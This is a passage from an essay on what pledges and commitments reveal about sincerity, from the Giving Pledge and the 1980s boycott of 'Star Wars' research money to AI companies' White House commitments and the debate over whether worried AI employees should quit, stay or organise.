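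A pledge can be useful even if many people break it. *The Pledging Puzzle* (2021), by the economists James Andreoni and Marta Serra-Garcia, reports an experiment in which people who chose to pledge had different motives from those who gave at once or refused. Thanking the pledgers made them less likely to back out. A charity can therefore use pledges to identify whom to approach again.

The Giving Pledge, which Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett started in 2010, is looser. Its members, who are billionaires or would be if they hadn't given so much away, promise to donate at least half of their wealth during their lives or in their wills. Sam Altman joined in 2024. The Independent's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman joins Giving Pledge* reported at the time that critics complained of little oversight of whether members followed through.

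The Institute for Policy Studies, a left-leaning think tank, reviewed the Giving Pledge on its 15th anniversary. The review's most quoted finding, which Observer's *Meet the 14 Billionaire Families and Individuals Who Joined the Giving Pledge* (2025) repeated, is that the wealth of the original American members had grown by 283%. That number is less damning than it sounds because it covers only the 32 of 57 original signatories who were still billionaires, which leaves out anyone who had given away enough to drop off the list. Members can also wait until they die to give, so a rising fortune in the meantime doesn't break the pledge.

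Signatories who have died are a fairer test of whether people keep the pledge. The institute counted 22 such Americans, eight of whom (36%) had given away half their wealth before they died or in their wills. The group is very small, and the institute may have missed gifts that were never made public. It found only one living couple, John and Laura Arnold, who had already met the target. It also estimated that about 80% of the original American signatories' giving had gone to private foundations, which can hold the money for decades.

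There is little better evidence than this for estimating the risk that a founder of Anthropic breaks his promise to give. It might be reasonable to think the risk is lower for him than for the average billionaire. He has promised more publicly than most, and many of his colleagues have given. He also says he expects AI to transform the world within years, which is a reason not to leave the giving to his heirs.

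### Refusing "Star Wars" money

In 1985 physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois began circulating a pledge neither to seek nor to accept funds from the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. The US government was spending heavily on the programme and wanted universities to do some of the research. By May 1986 about 3,700 professors and senior researchers had signed, along with about 2,800 graduate students and junior researchers. The signatories included 57% of the professors in the country's 20 leading physics departments.

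This promise was more demanding than those in most open letters, and outsiders could check it because universities and government agencies keep records of grants. But programme officials replied that they had far more proposals than they could fund, and critics objected that many signatories would never have applied. A cosmologist whose work had no use in missile defence gave up nothing by promising not to take the money, while a laser specialist might have given up the best funding available.

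Suppose that 300 of the 3,700 senior signatories would otherwise have applied, each with a 10% chance of a grant. Those 300 gave up that chance by signing, and the other 3,400 gave up nothing. The 300 signatures would be good evidence that those signatories objected to the programme, but a reader couldn't tell from the list which ones they were. A reader could make a fair guess by looking up each person's field and past military grants, but there seems to be no systematic study that does this, or that counts how many signatories later took the money.

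Some signatories also risked losing funding unrelated to the missile programme. In 1986 Donald Hicks, the Pentagon's head of research, made it known that he felt free to withhold funds from academics who spoke out against the department's projects. A physicist with a navy grant for other work then had reason to worry that her signature put that grant at risk, even if she had never wanted money for missile defence.

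The objection that most signatories lost nothing is also less serious if the boycott had another purpose. The organisers wanted Congress to know that a large part of the profession thought the shield was unworkable and dangerous. The cosmologist's opinion was useful for that purpose, although the laser specialist knew more about the subject.

AI company employees could make a similar promise about money they don't yet have. An engineer could pledge to refuse any new shares if her company drops a particular safety rule. She would keep her salary, and her employer could confirm whether she had taken the shares. Unlike a cosmologist's boycott, the pledge would cost Carl as much as it cost her.

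### Investors who sign up to responsible investing

Researchers have studied firms' promises more closely than individuals', because firms leave better records and can usually be compared with similar firms that did not sign. Investment firms that sign the UN-backed Principles for Responsible Investment, which date from 2006, promise to take account of environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters when they choose and manage investments. They pay a fee and report every year on what they have done. The organisers can expel a firm that falls short of some minimum requirements, though they rarely do.

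Rajna Gibson Brandon and colleagues, in *Do Responsible Investors Invest Responsibly?* (2022), compared the share portfolios of institutions that had and hadn't signed the Principles for Responsible Investment. They graded each portfolio using rating companies' ESG scores for the firms in it. Outside the United States, signatories held better-scoring portfolios than non-signatories, but American signatories did not. American signatories that had joined late, had recently performed badly or sold mainly to ordinary savers held worse-scoring portfolios than institutions that had never signed, which suggests that some firms signed to attract customers.

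In *Analyzing Active Fund Managers' Commitment to ESG* (2023), Soohun Kim and Aaron Yoon examined whether investment firms change after signing the UN Principles for Responsible Investment. They followed American mutual funds before and after their managers signed, and compared them with similar funds whose managers had not. The signatories' funds took in a lot of new money. Their ESG scores did not improve on average, although a small number of funds improved.

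Neither result means that every signatory was insincere. ESG ratings are crude, and rating companies often disagree about the same firm. But a signature that brings in customers attracts managers whether or not they care about the environment, for the same reason that all the employees signed in the example of Beth and Carl. The duty to report each year evidently didn't deter the managers who didn't care.

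### AI companies and the White House

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made voluntary commitments to the White House. These included testing models for dangerous abilities before release, sharing information about risks, and protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to copy it). Nine more companies joined over the following year. None of the companies faced a legal penalty for breaking the commitments.

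Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored all 16 companies that made the commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They divided the eight commitments into specific actions and searched for public evidence that each company had taken them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%. The average for the security of model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Companies that signed first scored higher than those that joined later.

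This study has no comparison group, so it can't show what the promises changed. The original seven included the largest developers, which would probably have tested their models more than the others anyway. The study also measured disclosure, so a company that guarded its weights well but didn't say how would score zero. A low score therefore means that outsiders can't verify the promise, which is a problem for anyone who has to rely on it, but it doesn't show that the company broke it.

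Sometimes only insiders can reveal whether a company kept a pledge. OpenAI promised in 2023 to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on the control of superintelligent AI. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received anything close to that amount and that the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests. OpenAI dissolved the team that month. The pledge included a specific number, but the public could not have known that OpenAI fell short of it if the people involved had stayed quiet.

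In September 2026 several chief executives signed an agreement at the White House on internal controls and outside auditors. The National reported that it was "billed as" morally binding. This newest commitment is easier to keep than earlier ones because each company decides what counts as robust control.

### The Business Roundtable

The Business Roundtable, a group of American chief executives, published the vaguest of these promises in August 2019. The 181 executives who signed it promised to run their companies for the benefit of customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders.

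The legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita doubted that the companies that signed the Business Roundtable's 2019 pledge to serve all stakeholders meant to change anything. For *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020), they asked companies which person or body had approved the decision to sign. Of the 48 that answered, 47 said their board of directors had not approved it. Boards normally approve important changes of direction, so the executives probably didn't think they were making one.

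In *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?* (2022), Bebchuk and Tallarita then examined the documents of more than 100 of the companies. Many had updated their governance guidelines since signing, but the updates generally didn't improve the position of anyone except shareholders. When investors formally proposed that companies put the statement into practice, most of the companies replied that signing it didn't require them to change. The study compares each company's documents with its promise and has no comparison group of companies that didn't sign. A company could also have treated its workers better without rewriting its guidelines.

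*Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?*, by Aneesh Raghunandan and Shivaram Rajgopal, compares companies that signed the Business Roundtable's August 2019 statement on corporate purpose with other public companies in the same industries. Official records show that the signatories had broken environmental and labour laws more often and paid more in penalties. They also spent more on lobbying. Much of this record predates the statement, so it shows what kind of company signed but can't show whether signing changed their behaviour. Companies with poor records may have had more to gain from signing.

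### From firms to employees

An engineer who signs a letter won't necessarily behave like an investment firm. An executive who signs for a company commits thousands of people who may never have heard of the promise, and his successor can ignore it. The engineer commits only herself, she probably dislikes lying, and her colleagues can remind her of what she signed. But no agency publishes her violations and no rating company scores her work, so she can break her word with much less risk that anyone outside will notice.

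Another difference is that funds gained customers by signing the investment principles, while an AI employee probably gains nothing comparable by adding her name to a list of a thousand. She should therefore be less tempted to sign insincerely, unless her manager will see whether she signed.

Firms that joined pledges late performed worse on them, and the same might well be true of individuals. American investors who joined late held worse portfolios, and the AI companies that joined late scored lower on their commitments. People who sign once a pledge has become popular may be following the crowd or trying to please someone. About 190 people signed *Pacing the Frontier* after OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it. A researcher could check in a few years whether the early signatories did more about pacing than these late ones, although some of the 190 surely signed late for unrelated reasons,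 such as being on holiday in July.

The studies of firms are directly relevant to the senior signatories. Dario Amodei can commit Anthropic to something when he signs, and anyone can check whether he meant it as Bebchuk and Tallarita did, by reading what the company later files, publishes and tells its investors. Mowshowitz did this with the prospectus in October and found that it played down the dangers of AI, and that Anthropic didn't intend to slow down unless the rest of the industry did too. The prospectus doesn't contradict the July letter, which asked for a way to slow everyone down together. But investors reading the prospectus would have learned less about the danger than readers of Amodei's essays.

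## The dispute over staying in a paid job

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, is the standard account of how people choose between leaving and staying to complain when an organisation they work for, belong to or buy from gets worse. Hirschman calls leaving "exit" and complaining "voice". Loyalty, in his sense, is the attachment that makes people try complaining before they leave.

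Complaints carry more weight when managers know that the person complaining could leave. Wiblin thinks AI companies already respond to this pressure, because they fear that staff will come to see them as "the bad guys" and that hiring talented people will become harder. An employee who has already left can't threaten to leave, and she can no longer argue her case in meetings. Hirschman's first example was Nigeria's railways, which stayed bad although shippers could use lorries instead. The shippers who would have complained loudest had already switched, so the managers heard little criticism. An AI company whose most frightened researchers resign first could likewise face little internal criticism and fail to improve.

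Someone who resigns can still speak out, as Kokotajlo and Coxon did. Hirschman thought leaving and speaking out made sense when an organisation harms everyone, since leaving quietly doesn't protect the person who leaves. A researcher who quits Anthropic, for example, is in as much danger from AI as she was before. But Hirschman also saw that the worse such an organisation gets, the more an insider may feel she has to stay to prevent the worst. He suspected that people often used this thought to excuse opportunism.

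### The argument over SURA

Scott Alexander's *Against SURA* restarted this argument among people who fear AI. According to the essay's definition, as quoted by Mowshowitz, SURA ("stop unilaterally and raise awareness") means that countries, companies and employees should all stop even if they expect their rivals to continue. Alexander objects that this leaves "no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway".

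Mowshowitz disagrees with the essay but tried to summarise it in terms that Alexander would accept. In his summary, Plan A is a global pause in AI development, and Plan C is everything people do if they can't get one. Alexander prefers Plan A but thinks it will probably fail, so he wants people to prepare for Plan C as well. Plan C works better if the companies building AI take its dangers seriously, and if every employee who fears AI quits, those companies lose the people who would make them careful.

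An example with invented numbers illustrates the disagreement. Suppose the world has a 20% chance of agreeing on a pause, and the chance that AI turns out well is 90% with a pause and 50% without one. The overall chance of a good outcome is then 58%. Now suppose that mass resignations would make the companies more reckless, lowering the chance of a good outcome without a pause to 48%. The resignations would have to raise the chance of a pause from 20% to about 24% to make up for this. Someone who thinks they would raise it to 30% should want people to quit, while someone who thinks they would raise it to only 21% should want them to stay.

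Mowshowitz calls the argument for preparing for both plans Alexander's strongest point, but he doubts that it tells any particular employee what to do, because the world needs people working on both plans and one person can work on either. He also thinks that reasonable versions of SURA would probably help Plan C as well. If he is right, resigning would involve no trade-off. He considers it obvious that people who quit major companies while raising the alarm have an effect.

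Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objected to Plan C on moral grounds in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). As he describes the plan, the careful companies race ahead of the careless ones, pause together at the last moment, make one AI system as safe as they can, and release it just before the others catch up. He thinks this amounts to openly trying to dominate the world with AI, because in both cases people decide they are the good guys and so should build the dangerous thing first. Buterin prefers rules that would make the world better if everyone followed them, and he credits Alexander's earlier essays with teaching him this.

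The industry's history partly supports Buterin's objection. *The Singularity Paradox*, Alberto's newsletter essay about Coxon, describes xAI as created to stop Anthropic from winning, Anthropic as created to stop OpenAI, and OpenAI as created to stop DeepMind. This simplifies the founders' motives, but they can't all have been right that theirs was the most careful company. Together they produced the race that each gives as a reason to keep going.

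Alexander replied that he had never given up on bargaining. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes him as saying that his first choice is a pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the companies most worried about AI. He accepted that those companies might not agree on one. Pace finds Alexander's position distasteful but insists that the best argument should win, rather than the side that publishes the most replies.

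There are options between quitting and carrying on. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, argues that Alexander attacked a weak version of stopping. A company could stop making its models more capable, move its researchers to safety work and products, and resume training if no other company followed. Irving concedes this is harder than it sounds, because the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were responding. He is writing about companies, but a researcher could make a similar offer to her manager, asking to move to safety work for six months and agreeing to review the decision afterwards.

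This dispute gives little support to critics who treat keeping a job as proof of insincerity. Alexander, who has no salary from an AI company, still thinks that many frightened employees should stay. He doesn't oppose every resignation, and has since recommended a legal charity, Psst, to employees considering quitting and advised them to attract as much attention as Coxon did. If informed people with no job at stake disagree about whether leaving helps, an employee may stay because they agree with Alexander.

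### Checking the reasons for staying

Carl, who likes his pay and doesn't fear AI, can give the same reasons for staying as Beth, who does fear it. Outsiders therefore learn little from the reasons. They learn more by asking what else a person would do if her stated reason were her real one.

Many employees justify staying by saying that a less careful person would replace them. This argument makes sense for the head of a safety team who would be hard to replace, but less sense for an engineer who makes models more capable. If the engineer is hard to replace, her departure slows the company down, which she says she wants, and if she is easy to replace, it does little harm. To justify staying, she would have to show that she makes the work safer in a way her replacement wouldn't.

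An engineer who believed this would try to move to a job where her care mattered, even if it paid less. She could name decisions she had changed, such as a release she had delayed until someone ran a missing test. She would also look for a careful successor so that she could leave, whereas Carl has no reason to do any of these things.

Influence over safety work is harder to check because most of it happens in private. Employees may also think they have influence when they have none. Hirschman used an account by James Thomson, who had worked in President Johnson's administration, to discuss officials there who had doubts about the Vietnam War. Their colleagues let them object, and even gave them a recognised role as dissenters, but continued with the war. This arrangement could let the doubters feel they had done their duty and everyone else feel they had heard both sides.

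An employee who wanted to avoid this trap would decide in advance what would count as failure. In January, for example, she might tell a lawyer or a trusted friend that she would leave if the company hadn't given outside inspectors access to its models by December. She would also use her influence, even though that means annoying people and sometimes losing, because an employee who always saves it for a more important fight behaves just like one who never intends to fight.

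Access to information is valuable only if the employee eventually uses it, as insiders did when they revealed that OpenAI had broken its promise of computing power for its safety team. A sincere insider would report dangers to managers, regulators or legislators when the law allows it. But a secret source must look like a loyal employee. Alexander warns that companies check how often each person opened a document before it leaked, so even rereading a worrying report can attract suspicion. An employee who stays silent for several years may be acting carefully, or may never have planned to tell anyone.

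Of the reasons for staying, earning money to donate is the easiest to test. Suppose a researcher earns $1.8 million a year, mostly in shares, and could earn $200,000 at a charity. If she stays only to donate, she should be willing to live on roughly what the charity would pay her and give away most of the rest after tax. If she gives away only $180,000, wanting the money for herself better explains why she stays. She also needs reason to think her donations do more good than her work does harm. Her gifts should be irrevocable, for the same reasons that the founders' pledges are weak evidence.

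An outsider can learn much more from checks like these than from the fact that someone stayed. Suppose 100 signatories say they are staying to influence safety, and 60 of them mean it. Over two years, half of the 60 do something that damages their careers, such as opposing a release in public, and so do two of the other 40. Of the 32 people who acted, 30 are sincere, or 94%. Of the 68 who didn't, 30 are sincere, or 44%. An outsider should be less confident that the people who didn't act are sincere, but would be wrong to conclude that none of them are.

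Critics reply that people are good at finding noble reasons for what they already want to do, which is plausible, especially when salaries are large. Alberto writes that many people leave the industry after they stop believing the arguments that cast them as humanity's saviours, which suggests that the arguments seemed more convincing from inside it. But an employee who has talked herself into staying may be as frightened as one who resigns. If she is rationalising, that is a reason to doubt that her staying does any good or that she will act when the time comes. It is a weaker reason to doubt that she is afraid, because an employee who felt no fear would have less to rationalise.

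The other reply is that outsiders can't verify influence inside a company, and any employee can easily say they would act if they could. Employees could partly solve this serious problem by writing down their objections when they make them and letting an outside lawyer confirm the dates later. Inspectors with nearly the same access as staff, such as those Anthropic agreed to admit from METR, could ask who had raised concerns and what managers did about them. An employee who claims influence but resists every such check deserves less trust than one who has no way to arrange any.

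### What employees can do without resigning

Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff two days after Coxon's resignation. According to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), she encouraged people who stayed in their jobs to ask "how to use your leverage in staying". The group wants stronger safeguards and aims to help workers act together to hold companies to their safety commitments.

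Speaking against the company by name is the simplest use of this leverage. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a non-profit that lobbies for AI regulation, said in the same article, which The New York Times first published, that people had long kept quiet for fear of seeming alarmist, but that this was changing. Dissent therefore became less risky once many people were doing it, so an employee who spoke up a year earlier, when few others had, gave better evidence of her belief.

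Refusing a task is more disruptive. In early 2018, a group of Google engineers refused to build a security feature that would have helped the company win sensitive military contracts, Bloomberg reported that June. Colleagues called them the Group of Nine. One of Bloomberg's sources said a senior executive then postponed the feature. The engineers kept their jobs and still affected what the company built. Resigning might not have had that effect.

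Employees can also threaten to leave together. Suppose a company would gain $20 million by releasing a model without a safety test, and would lose $5 million for every researcher who quit. If managers are sure that everyone who threatens to quit will do so, five researchers are enough to stop the release. If managers think each has only a 25% chance of quitting, it takes 17. People who join for appearances therefore weaken everyone else's threat. When OpenAI staff threatened to quit in 2023 unless Altman returned, their threat was more believable because Microsoft had already offered them jobs.

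If employees threaten to resign over the release of a model and the company holds it back, they lose nothing, so outsiders can't judge them by what they gave up. Outsiders learn more if the company releases the model anyway. An employee who then stays has broken a promise whose terms she chose herself. She might have learned something that changed her mind, but she should be able to say what it was.

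### Striking, and what the law protects

Alexander suggests that organised researchers should demand a date for admitting outside inspectors, or information about how much computing power goes to safety. An organised staff could also help managers who want to keep their word, because a company's promise is more believable if employees will investigate and complain when the company breaks it.

Alexander also sees an advantage in deals between staff at rival companies. Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic feared that agreeing with each other to slow down might break antitrust law, The Irish Times reported. Alexander thinks that agreements between groups of workers would get less scrutiny. If staff at both companies refused to build a certain kind of model, neither company would have to worry that the other would build it first. He admits that some of these deals might be borderline legal, especially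 if they looked like a secret arrangement between the chief executives. Meta or the Chinese company DeepSeek could still build the model.

American labour law protects concerted activity, but with large gaps for AI researchers. It excludes supervisors, so researchers who manage teams may have no protection, although they have the most influence. Employees who refuse some tasks while drawing full pay usually lose protection too, because the labour board treats this as a partial strike. Repeating the Group of Nine's refusal could therefore be legally riskier than walking out altogether.

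Criticising the product can also be grounds for dismissal. In 1953 the Supreme Court ruled against television technicians who had been fired for handing out leaflets. The leaflets attacked the quality of their station's programmes and didn't mention the technicians' contract dispute. An engineer who tells the public that her company's model is dangerous, without connecting this to her working conditions, might lose a similar case.

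Alexander suggests starting with an issue that affects jobs directly. Staff who don't fear extinction might still join a protest about AI systems taking over AI research, since those systems would be doing the researchers' work. Human extinction is a poor legal basis for a strike because, as Alexander explains the rule, a disaster counts as a workplace issue only if it would harm the workplace more than it would harm everything else.

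A California law that took effect in January 2026 covers some of what federal labour law leaves out. It bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing employees responsible for managing critical safety risks if they report a specific and substantial catastrophic danger to the authorities. It doesn't protect an ordinary engineer who posts her fears online.

Employees who strike over working conditions are protected against dismissal, but the company can hire permanent replacements and make the strikers wait for a vacancy. Ana, who earns $300,000 a year, would lose about $11,500 in salary during a two-week strike. Carl would pay up to $100,000 for a reputation for sincerity, so he might join her. If striking also carried a 10% chance of losing $1 million in shares, he would probably keep working. Legal protection therefore makes a strike larger but makes each striker's participation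 weaker evidence of commitment. That trade-off benefits organisers who want to change what a company does.

The Coalition's known work is supporting employees and exploring ways to organise, and neither Alexander nor The Irish Times describes a strike or joint refusal by its members. The clearest case of AI company staff suffering consequences for acting together is still the 2024 sit-ins at Google, after which the company dismissed about 28 people within days and about 50 in all, by the campaigners' count. Sofia Liguori's protest at Google DeepMind in 2026 did not go as far as a strike, though she later wished for one.

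Employees who plan to use their leverage later may have less of it by then. Alexander thinks AI could begin to make researchers obsolete as early as 2027, and a strike puts little pressure on a company that no longer needs the strikers. An employee who says she is staying to act at the decisive moment should therefore be able to say roughly when that moment will come.
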